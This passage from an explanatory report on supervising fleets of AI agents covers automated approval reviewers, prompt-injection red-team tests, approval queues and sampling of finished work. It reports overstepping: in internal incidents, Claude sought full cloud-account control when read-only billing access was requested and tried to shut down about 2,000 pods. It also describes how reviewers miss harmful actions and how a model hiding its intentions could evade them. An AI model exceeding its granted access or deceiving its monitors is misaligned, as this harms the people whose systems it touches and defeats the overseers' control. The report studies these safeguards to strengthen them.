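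That figure includes edits inside the project, which auto mode is designed not to check. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did check, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and stopped 31.9% of the good ones. Agents finished the job safely in 32.8% of cases with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks, so the reviewer helped only slightly.

Ji and colleagues say that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because ordinary work contains far fewer close calls. They tested only one agent model, in April 2026. Another model judged most of the results, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The study is best read as a warning about vague instructions, and it can't be used to estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

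In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 14.8% of 682 coding tasks with a hidden danger ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. On 102 harder tasks, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval, a difference that could be due to chance with so few tasks. But agents safely completed only 44.0% of the 682 tasks with auto mode, compared with 57.4% with no approval step.

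These comparisons are rough because the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's reviewer instead of Anthropic's own model, and ran the agent that needed no approval in different software. Still, the results suggest that an automated reviewer can miss much of the harm while interfering with good work.

Two tests that Anthropic arranged with outside firms look much better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the reviewer with invented cases. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is fairly good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the cases Anthropic had studied.

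The other firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to take over agents with planted instructions. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with every permission check turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the reviewer, the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer added.

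Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with its reviewer, Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds. Anthropic paid for the test and notes that OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, also favours auto mode. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity. But users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

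The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also look suspicious, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. The real numbers may be very different, but Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. That figure and a matched set of tasks would make the comparison much stronger.

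### Blind spots that both models share

A common objection to automated review is that it relies on one model to check another. The company Backslash Security accepts that the reviewer is almost certainly better than a person who approves nearly everything, but questions whether we should "trust AI to secure AI". If both models misunderstand a command in the same way, the reviewer will not catch the mistake.

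Anthropic partly addresses this problem by withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, so that the agent can't pass on its reasoning. OpenAI responds that the two models have different jobs. The main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat a boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

Neither answer helps if the reviewer lacks the information it needs, such as the contents of a script that the command runs. Wu and colleagues built pairs of tasks, one harmful and one harmless, with the same request and command. Reviewers that judged from text tended to treat both tasks in a pair alike. A stricter reviewer stopped more of the harmful commands, but it also stopped 61.8% of the harmless ones. The agent and auto mode's reviewer came from different companies in these tests, so using a different company's model as the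 reviewer wouldn't fix the problem by itself.

Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a closed-off copy of the project and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses the command, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code, harm on the harder tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the harmless twins. On the 682 tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. A decision typically took about three seconds.

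This looks promising, but the researchers tested their own invention, partly on tasks they had designed, and ran each task only once. It also works only for effects that the software can reverse. A trial run can show that a command would delete a database, but a payment or an email has to wait until after the decision.

Simon Willison would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, because of the risk of planted instructions. That approach doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but the finance clerk's agents would still need access to the money, as they would in any sandbox.

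### What counts as permission

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. A user might have asked for a general tidy-up without mentioning the destructive step, or approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

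People would find some of these cases hard too. If a clerk tells an agent to "sort out the duplicate invoices", it is unclear whether the agent may cancel a payment that is already on its way. The reviewer has only the clerk's words to go on. A colleague reading the same words might also guess wrong, but could ask the clerk.

Being stricter doesn't help much here either. Ji and colleagues compared low-impact settings with high-impact ones, such as services that customers were using. The miss rate was lower in the high-impact settings (74.7%, compared with 88.1%), but the false-alarm rate was higher (34.8%, compared with 9.2%). The reviewer was more cautious there but not much better at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones.

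Anthropic has since created a category of actions that the reviewer is supposed never to approve, such as sending code or secrets outside the firm. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or carry it out personally. The reviewer also now receives some facts it used to lack, including whether the destination for code is public or private. Supervisors can help by stating in the original instruction what the agent may delete, send or pay. This takes a minute, and the instruction applies to every agent that receives it.

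### When nobody is watching

Claude Code's auto mode went from a preview to a default in less than five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it on 24 March for one type of plan, and the company opened it to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still started in manual mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the starting mode on every plan.

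On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team customers. This extends automated approval well beyond programming, but Anthropic says its published data apply only to Claude Code. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files that they can restore, but people using agents for email or travel may have no similar way to undo mistakes.

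OpenAI's staff have moved the same way, and by the end of April most of their use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens, went through Auto-review. Anthropic reports that customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more sets of code changes, though the people who chose it may have been more productive anyway.

When agents interrupt less often, people have less reason to check on them. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when he needs to. His team also leaves agents working after everyone has gone home. If the approving model misses a bad action at 2 a.m., people may not notice until morning, when other agents may have built on it.

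The developers don't claim that their automated reviewers can replace careful people. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who checked every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI warns that Auto-review can be misled and comes with no guarantees. It also says that a model deliberately hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

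At launch, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Its later documentation doesn't list isolation as a requirement and describes a sandbox as an extra layer of defence. The reviewer model has improved since March, but its published miss rates are still too high for a fleet that works all night to go without isolation.

People can also easily forget advice to review high-stakes changes when the default setting no longer pauses for approval. The Nuro engineer switches back to manual approval when Claude Code reviews colleagues' work on his behalf, and reads each review before it goes out. This works as long as he remembers to switch. A firm can avoid relying on memory by marking such actions "ask", which sends them to a person regardless of what the reviewing model would have decided. If one checked action in a thousand were marked this way, the 200 agents would send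 ten requests an hour, leaving one supervisor up to six minutes for each.

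## Designing the request and the queue

Six minutes is plenty of time to judge a request if the facts are on the screen, but not if the supervisor has to search three systems for them. The supervisor also needs to open the most urgent request first. The firm can help with both by deciding what each request must contain and how the queue is ordered.

### What a request should contain

Suppose one of the finance clerk's agents sends this: "Agent 4 wants to update supplier record 2217. Allow?" The update might correct a postcode, or it might send every future payment to a fraudster. A careful clerk will spend several minutes finding out what the agent already had on file, and a busy one will probably click "Allow". A better version looks like this:

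| Part of the request | What the clerk reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Change the bank account for Harlow Roofing from the one ending 4410 to one ending 9032 |
| Purpose | Pay invoice 1186, for £8,400, due on Friday |
| What it changes | All future payments to Harlow, including three this month worth £21,600 |
| Can someone undo it? | The clerk can change the record back, but would need the bank's help to recover money already sent |
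| Evidence | A letter attached to the invoice, from an email address Harlow has not used before; the last 14 payments went to the old account |
| Alternatives | Pay the old account, or hold the invoice while the clerk rings the number in the signed contract |
| If nobody answers | The account stays the same, the agent holds the invoice, and the request expires at 3 p.m. on Friday |

Most clerks would now ring the roofer. The new email address and the 14 earlier payments matter most, and an agent could easily leave both out by writing "supplier has asked us to update its details", which is true as far as the agent knows. The accounts software should fill in such facts itself where possible, because an agent that has misread the letter will describe it wrongly, and an attacker who has taken over the agent can make it write a reassuring summary.

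Automated reviewers need this kind of information too. Anthropic now gives its reviewer the state of a programmer's files before any command that could discard unsaved changes. A person who sees only the command can't tell whether it is harmless or could destroy a day's work, because that depends on whether there are unsaved changes.

The extra information that helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also roughly doubled the time they took. Seven rows are reasonable for a request to approve a changed bank account, but too many for a request to run a routine test. If all of a firm's routine requests need seven rows, the firm is probably sending too many of them to a person.

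The supervisor also needs more choices than yes and no. Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents, offers two kinds of human check. User confirmation lets a person accept or refuse an action as proposed. Return of control lets the person change the action's details or add information before it runs. If an agent proposes paying the right supplier the wrong amount, return of control lets a clerk correct the amount instead of refusing the payment and waiting for another attempt.

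### Which request comes first

The harm a request could do is often unrelated to its urgency. A £2 million payment due next week can wait until the afternoon, but it needs careful reading. A £90 delivery charge may need an answer at once because the driver is at the door, but answering takes only ten seconds. Potential harm should mainly determine how long the supervisor spends on a request, and urgency should determine when they open it. Potential harm and urgency are linked when harm is already happening and grows with every minute of waiting.

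Suppose the clerk returns from a meeting at 10:00 and finds four requests. The table shows the cost of delay from 10:00 until the clerk answers each one.

| Request | Arrived | Time to answer | Cost per minute of delay | Total cost in order of arrival | Total cost with the costliest delay first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the layout of a monthly report | 9:40 | 10 minutes | £0.10 | £1.00 | £2.00 |
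| Say which office should bear a repair bill | 9:45 | 1 minute | £0.50 | £5.50 | £5.00 |
| Approve a payment that a lorry driver is waiting for | 9:50 | 5 minutes | £2.00 | £32.00 | £18.00 |
| Decide whether to stop a payment run that seems to be paying suppliers twice | 9:55 | 4 minutes | £50.00 | £1,000.00 | £200.00 |
| All four | | 20 minutes | | £1,038.50 | £225.00 |

The clerk does 20 minutes of work whatever the order. Handling the requests as they arrive lets the double payments continue for all 20 minutes, whereas starting with the request that costs the most to delay stops them after four. The only added cost is a pound for the longer wait on the report layout.

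A slightly better rule divides the cost per minute by the time the answer takes, because a quick answer holds up the other requests less. Here it moves the repair bill ahead of the lorry and saves 50p. It saves more when many quick questions are stuck behind long reviews.

In practice, losses from delay seldom grow at a steady rate. A payment with an early-payment discount that ends at noon can wait until 11:55 without loss, but the whole discount is gone by 12:01, so the queue needs to account for deadlines too. It also needs a way to reach requests for which delay does little harm, such as the report layout, which would otherwise never get to the top on a busy day. Requests could move up as they age, or the clerk could set aside half an hour at the end of the day for the less urgent ones.

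The firm should decide how much harm a delay does for each type of request, rather than leave this to the agents. An agent with information only about its own job can't compare that job's urgency with that of 40 others.

### Whether software should choose what the supervisor sees next

If software can calculate the best order, it could show the supervisor one request at a time. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (2011). They used the maze task described earlier, in which people sent simulated robots to collect objects and get out within eight minutes.

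The study began with 16 people who each ran teams of two to eight robots. With eight robots, people could have improved their scores by leaving some unused, but only three did. Most sent in too many robots and then spent the last minute rushing them out carrying nothing. People under time pressure evidently need some help deciding what to attend to.

The researchers used data from these sessions to build a computer model of the task, then used it to search for the order of attention that would give the highest score. In the middle of the session, this order put jobs that the robots couldn't do alone ahead of rerouting robots that were already on their way. In the last three minutes, sending more robots in had low priority. The model predicted that people who followed this order would score nearly three points more and lose fewer than half as many robots.

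Twelve people then ran eight robots in each of three modes. In manual mode, they chose which robot to attend to. In guided mode, the software highlighted the robots it recommended, but they could pick any robot. In automatic mode, they clicked "Next" and the software chose, although they could turn a recommendation off.

The scores did not differ significantly between the three modes, though the average was lowest in automatic mode. People spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot in automatic mode than in manual mode, partly because they hadn't chosen the robot and had to work out what it was doing, but they reported a lower workload. Eight of the 12 people liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least.

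The recommendations changed people's behaviour only a little. Participants' choices matched the model's about 60% of the time in guided mode and about 50% in manual mode. Three quarters of the participants didn't think the recommendations were ideal or important, but several said a highlight had drawn their attention to a robot they would otherwise have missed.

Small changes could also make the model inaccurate. A computer upgrade between the two experiments made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one part of the task from 20 seconds to 15 and skewed the predictions. Crandall and colleagues concluded that software should guide people's attention rather than dictate it.

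The scores only weakly support that conclusion. Guided mode didn't significantly beat manual mode either, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a modest difference. The case for guidance depends more on what people preferred and on how easily the model went wrong. Still, guidance seems a sensible default for agents, because their supervisors often have information that isn't in the queue. A clerk who sees that a request is at the top because a lorry is waiting can skip it if they know the lorry has left.

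Switching would probably add much more than 1.6 seconds in an office, where the clerk may have to put down one contract and pick up another. When a delay would do little harm, the queue can reduce switching by grouping requests by project.

### Duplicates, expiry and what the agent does meanwhile

Suppose a supplier's website goes down and 12 agents each ask whether to try again later. At 90 seconds each, answering them all takes 18 minutes, while a single grouped request might take two. Grouping also spares the clerk repeated messages, which were associated with lower acceptance among the clinicians in the alert study.

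One careless click on a group of 12 requests can also cause 12 mistakes. Twelve invoices with changed bank accounts look like duplicates, but 11 of the changes may be genuine and one fraudulent. The queue should group requests only when the same facts settle all of them, and it should let the clerk remove a request from the group and answer it separately.

Requests can go out of date. Suppose an agent asks on Monday to delete a branch of code that nobody has touched for a year. On Wednesday a colleague starts using the branch again, and on Thursday the supervisor approves the deletion, relying on Monday's description. The request should have expired by then, or the agent should have checked the branch again just before deleting it. Approvals also need an expiry time, because the situation can change before the agent acts.

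A request that expires needs a default outcome. If silence counted as permission to pay an invoice, an overloaded supervisor would approve every request they didn't reach in time. But continuing as before isn't always safe either. In the example of the double payments, the agent should pause the payment run before asking.

Suppose pausing cuts the cost of that delay from £50 a minute to £1, the cost of paying some suppliers a little late. Answering the four requests in order of arrival would then cost £58.50, about a quarter of what the best order cost without the pause. In this example, pausing by default in the one dangerous case saves more than sorting the whole queue.

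While it waits for an answer, an agent can stop or move on to other work. Stopping is simple, and toolmakers support it well. LangChain's software for building agents saves an agent's state between steps so that it can pause for a person. DBOS, which makes similar software, gives an example in which a waiting agent resumes when the supervisor answers. Moving on makes better use of the agent's time if the other work doesn't depend on the answer. If it does, a refusal may mean undoing hours of work.

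Some agents also monitor for problems, and this monitoring ends when the agent stops. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026) describes Autopilot, a Microsoft office agent that handles continuing jobs for days or weeks. When it reaches its spending limit, it stops both its automated work and its monitoring. A supervisor who hears nothing from such an agent needs to know whether all is well or the agent has reached its limit.

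### Approving a plan once or every step

An agent that moves a supplier list to a new system might take 30 steps. If a clerk approves each step separately, spending ten seconds reading it and 30 seconds getting back into their own work, the approvals take 20 minutes and interrupt the clerk 30 times. Reading the whole plan carefully might take five minutes and interrupt the clerk once.

The two kinds of approval also reveal different mistakes. A plan can show that the agent has chosen the wrong system or forgotten to make a backup, or that two steps that are harmless on their own would together leak a confidential file. A prompt for a single step shows the exact command, which the plan may have left vague, but not what the agent is working toward.

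Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, since people who approved both without reading them would rarely reject either.

However, a plan also gives people more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of steps, whether they come up one at a time or in a plan, and each objection is independent of the others. The chance of objecting to at least one step in a 16-step plan is

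1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

So the same level of attention to each step could produce the whole gap. This is only an illustration, because real plans vary in length and objections to their steps are probably related. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of something to add, and they lose little by refusing before any work has started.

Even if people read plans more closely, they may still reject good ones and approve bad ones. As with single requests, only a test using plans with known faults could show how well they judge.

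An agent may also depart from a plan after a person approves it. In two of Anthropic's internal incidents, Claude strayed far from its task. In one, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to get a role with full control of the cloud account. In the other, during a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small units of running software. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode stopped Claude in both cases. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone had approved a plan in either case, but a plan that said "set up billing access" would have looked fine to a reviewer.

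Some departures from an approved plan are necessary because an agent often writes the plan before opening the files, then learns something from them that changes what it needs to do. One solution is to turn the plan into limits on which systems the agent may change, how much it may spend and whom it may contact. Software can then check each action against those limits and request approval only when an action falls outside them. The supervisor would review the proposed change without having to reread the rest of the plan.

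Very frequent checks can also stall a long job. In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, Laurynas Adomaitis of the Swedish institute RISE describes agents that spent two weeks building a large piece of software. They got stuck in loops when every step needed full validation, and finished only after they could leave some faults for later. This is one researcher's account of one experiment, and deferring faults suits code that agents can repair much better than payments they can't take back.

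Microsoft Research's prototype Magentic-UI lets the user edit and approve the plan before work starts, then asks for approval again before actions that are hard to undo. In tests on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with help from a simulated user who had extra information. The simulated user was a language model, so the result shows that the agent can use good answers, but not that people would supply them.

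### The inboxes that exist

*Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) presented LangChain's Agent Inbox a month before Nadella described his very similar inbox for agents. Agents can send the user three kinds of message. They use "notify" to tell the user about an event they can't act on, such as a document that needs a signature. They use "question" to ask for information they lack, such as whether the user wants to attend a conference. They use "review" to ask the user to approve an action, edit it or give feedback on it.

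LangChain first sent these messages through Slack, a workplace chat service. Slack was good at getting people's attention, but after a few messages went unanswered, a backlog built up and people lost track of it. The Agent Inbox keeps every open request in one place, like a customer support system. At launch it sorted requests only by time and served one person, but Chase planned to add sorting by priority and a way to assign requests to different people. In an early post about the idea, LangChain imagined a dashboard showing each request's priority and called the result "an inbox for humans to assist agents on certain tasks".

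*What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes the version of Microsoft's product that went on general sale in May 2026. Its dashboard directs administrators to "pending agent requests", which ask them to release a whole agent to the staff, and to agents with exceptions, which include errors in an agent's conversations. It therefore differs from Nadella's inbox, although it sounds similar. The administrator checks an agent's permissions and access to data before releasing it. This check is useful, but it doesn't help the clerk decide whether to pay a particular £60,000 invoice.

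Microsoft expanded Agent 365 at Ignite, its annual conference, in November 2026. Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May. The additions, some of which were still in preview, include a continuously updated view of each agent's risk, analysis of what agents cost and achieve, and identities for agents from other companies such as Google, Salesforce and OpenAI. They help an administrator find a risky agent and the person responsible for it, which is necessary before anyone can correct the agent.

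The Copilot feature Today was the closest thing at Ignite to Nadella's inbox. According to TecnoAndroid's *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l’agente che lavora senza prompt* (2026), it covers email, meetings, tasks and chat, and updates a list of priorities through the day. The user may find a reply already drafted or a forgotten reminder ready to send. These are much like the three drafts Nadella described, but Today was only in private preview.

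Mynavi News reports that users can set Microsoft's Autopilot to ask before important actions. Each Autopilot has its own identity and a named person responsible for it. But at first, only some American customers in Microsoft's early-access programme could use Autopilot. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features at the conference, of which only 76 were generally available.

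GitHub's Agent HQ, announced in October 2025, lets programmers assign work to coding agents from several companies and follow it all in one view. Many programmers still keep a separate terminal window open for each agent. Adomaitis told RISE that this works but "it is very poor" as an interface, because it doesn't show what the agents are doing or how their work is related. He has explored displays modelled on strategy games, in which a supervisor sees agents laid out in space and can group, stop and start them with simple commands. This resembles how the drone commanders handled their swarm, and would probably suit similar jobs best.

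Most of the parts Nadella asked for therefore exist, but in different products and at different stages of development. Agents can send notifications, ask questions and wait for approval, and administrators can see which agents a company has. A prioritized list for one person's working day is available in preview. These descriptions come mostly from the makers or from reports of their announcements, and they don't show whether people using the products catch more bad requests.

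## Checking finished work in full or by sample

Even the best inbox doesn't help a clerk oversee an agent that never asks for approval. When agents run without stopping, the clerk has to check a pile of finished work instead of a queue of approval requests. The overnight notice about 140 paid invoices needed no answer, but somebody still has to check whether the payments were right.

Software is the best-measured case because programmers' tools record every change and who reviewed it. A programmer or an agent submits a set of changes as a pull request so others can inspect them. Merging the pull request adds its changes to the shared version of the program. A revert is a later change that undoes a merged one, often because something broke.

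### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025.

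The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

Human review didn't keep pace. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because volume also grew, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. The records don't show whether those who approved without comment had read the code. Some may have read it and said nothing because an AI reviewer had already made the obvious points.

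The usual signs of trouble changed little. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, although the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the lost review was useless. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were looking. Reverts also miss code that works now but will be hard to change later. The study covers a single company with no limit on its AI spending, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

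### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of software production in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (recorded bundles of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but produced only 30% more releases (packaged, numbered versions of a program).

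Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing pull requests and managing releases. Their figures fit a model in which AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at those steps, but they inferred the bottleneck from this pattern and didn't time any reviewers. Releases also needn't rise in step with commits, because a team can put more changes into each release. The estimate for releases covers only developers who had made releases before adopting the tools.

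A shortage of review can therefore delay work or let it go out with less checking. Both happened at the company in the first study. Pull requests with written human reviews took longer to finish, and the company kept up mainly by sending fewer pull requests through that kind of review.

### What each kind of checking finds

A firm that can't read all its agents' work carefully still has several ways to check it.

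| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | Any fault a careful reader would recognise, including rare ones | Faults that readers skim past when there is too much to read |
| Run automatic tests on everything | Known kinds of fault, in every item | Faults nobody wrote a test for, and good work on the wrong task |
| Read the riskiest items | Costly faults in the places where the firm expects them | Faults in items that looked safe |
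| Read a random sample | Common faults, including kinds nobody expected | Most rare faults |

When people try to check all finished work, the volume changes how they read. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. About 35% of those who answered the question said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Forty-seven percent said this had become more common since the arrival of AI-written code, while 19% said it had become rarer.

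Fatigue doesn't affect automatic tests, and they work well for checks with a definite right answer, such as whether an invoice total adds up. They are worse at catching subtle errors. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the problem it was meant to solve but would have broken the way people viewed their mail about 99% of the time. The team noticed only after the change had gone in.

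An AI reviewer can look for faults that no fixed test covers. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested such reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer caught 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. It also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after the merge, so it can add to human review. But AI reviewers did worse on large changes, on private company code, and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the program. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

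In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the people with the most to review were the keenest to get help. Of the changes to working practice that didn't depend on AI reviewers, the one respondents most often picked as helpful was having authors check their own work before submitting it. This reflects respondents' opinions rather than a measured effect, but the practice makes sense for agents too, since an agent can run the tests and correct simple mistakes before a person opens the file.

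Checking the riskiest items focuses attention where a mistake would do the most harm, but it relies on the firm's judgment of what is risky. If the agents have misunderstood something about ordinary invoices, a person who reads only the large ones may never notice. A random sample can catch such errors because it doesn't depend on anyone guessing where they are.

### How large a sample

Suppose 1% of the agents' finished items are faulty. The chance that one item picked at random is sound is 99%, and the chance that *n* items are all sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 299 items this comes to just under 5%. If the fault rate is 1% or more, a random sample of 299 will therefore contain at least one fault at least 95% of the time. A firm that finds none can be 95% confident, in this sense, that the rate is below 1%. The general formula is

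sample size = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − fault rate), rounded up

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| To show that the fault rate is below | Items to check, with no fault found |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 |

When a check finds no errors, dividing three by the number of items checked gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and pointed out that a complication that hasn't occurred yet can still happen. The shortcut also gives the earlier figure of 1 in 1,700 for an agent that has taken 5,000 actions without causing harm.

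The sample size hardly depends on how much work the agents produce. A firm needs to check about 299 items whether its agents finish 5,000 a day or 50,000, so the share of work it checks shrinks as the fleet grows. But the calculation applies only if software picks the items at random, not if the checker takes the first 299 of the morning or the agents choose which work to show.

The test can also fail work that is well within the 1% target. If the true fault rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 items will contain at least one fault about 78% of the time. A firm that decides beforehand to tolerate one fault can check 473 items instead and draw the same conclusion if it finds no more than one.

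The 1% is an upper limit, not an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such limits can cause problems when people use them in later calculations. If a firm put 1% into the earlier formula for whether a review is worth its cost, it might pay for far more reviewing than it needs. It would do better to estimate the rate from everything it knows, including earlier samples and similar work.

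### Rare disasters and careless checkers

Sampling suits fairly common faults that the firm can repair, such as charging a bill to the wrong office. When a few turn up in the sample, the firm finds the cause and corrects the rest.

Sampling is poorly suited to catching rare disasters. Suppose one item in 100,000 would ruin the firm, and the agents finish 5,000 a day. Such an item would appear about once every 20 days, and a daily sample of 299 would have only a 6% chance of including it. Even then, the checker would see it only after it had happened. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would mean reading every item for 60 days without finding a single case. It is far better to block such actions or make them wait for approval.

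The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every fault in the sample. If the checker catches only half of them, a clean sample of 299 shows only that the fault rate is below about 2%, and the firm needs a clean sample of 598 to show that it is below 1%. If the checker caught only 13.6% of faults, the same share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment, a clean sample of 299 would be compatible with a fault rate of more than 7%. That figure is only an illustration, because checking finished work is a different task, but people who rarely find a fault may well start to skim.

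A larger sample can make up for a checker who misses faults at random, as long as the firm knows roughly how many get missed, but not for one who doesn't recognise a certain kind of mistake. A clerk who thinks Leeds repairs belong to the Hull office will pass that error even if it appears in all 299 items checked.

### One day's output of 5,000 items

A firm can combine the methods. Suppose 200 agents each process 25 invoices a day, matching each one to an order and charging it to an office. Payments go out on Fridays, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. Software first checks all 5,000 invoices for wrong totals, duplicates and missing orders.

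A rule then picks out 100 high-risk invoices, such as those above £10,000 or from new suppliers, and people read all of them. Software draws a random sample of 299 from the other 4,900.

| Part of the day's output | Items | Items a person reads | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk invoices | 100 | 100 | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| All other invoices | 4,900 | 299 | 2 minutes | 10 hours |
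| Whole day | 5,000 | 399 | | 20 hours |

If each person reads for seven hours a day, this takes three people. Reading all 5,000 at the same speeds would take 173 hours and require 25 people.

If the sample contains no mistakes, the firm can conclude that fewer than 49 of the 4,900 ordinary invoices are faulty. That may still leave dozens of mistakes a day. The firm can accept this if each mistake takes ten minutes to fix, but probably not if each one costs £500.

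When a checker finds a fault in the sample, correcting that invoice is less useful than finding and preventing similar faults. Suppose a Leeds repair was charged to Hull. Software can search the other invoices for Leeds addresses, which may uncover 40 more faults. The firm can also add the search to its automatic tests and correct the agents' instructions.

Checking a sample also tests the rule that sorts the invoices. A checker might find that a supplier sent a £9,900 bill and two others on the same day, which together would have counted as high-risk. Nadella could check the email drafts that go out without his review in the same way.

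### Letting review speed set the number of agents

In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) gives the rule, "Scale fleet to review rate, not the UI". The software may let a person start 20 agents, but he says they should run only as many as they can review properly, which he puts in the low single digits for most people. He bases this on his own experience of running coding agents, not on measurements. He borrows the idea from computer systems in which a producer slows down when the consumer falls behind. A firm could do the same by having agents stop taking new jobs once the amount of unchecked work reaches a set limit.

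In the invoice example, the number of agents one person can check depends heavily on the kind of checking. Each agent produces one high-risk invoice every two days, which averages three minutes of reading a day, and enough ordinary invoices to take another 49 minutes. Someone who reads every invoice and spends seven hours a day doing so can therefore keep up with eight agents.

If the same person reads only the high-risk invoices and a sample of 299 spread over five days, the sample takes two hours a day. The other five hours are enough to read the high-risk invoices from 100 agents. But the firm needs a week to reach its conclusion about the 1%, and that conclusion applies to the week's average. If the agents' model or instructions change midweek, the firm has to start the count again.

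These 100 agents all do the same job. If they did many different jobs, one that made up 0.5% of the output could go wrong every time and still have a 22% chance of not appearing in the sample. Each important job would need its own sample, and ten such jobs would take 20 hours of reading a day instead of two. Coding agents working on separate projects are closer to this case, which may be why Osmani's number is so small.

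He also recommends letting finished work build up and reviewing several agents' output in one sitting, because it takes time to get back into each project after a break. This saves attention but leaves mistakes undiscovered for longer. Waiting is reasonable for invoices that nobody will pay before Friday, but less so for code that other agents are already building on.

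## Preparing for surges and for stopping the fleet

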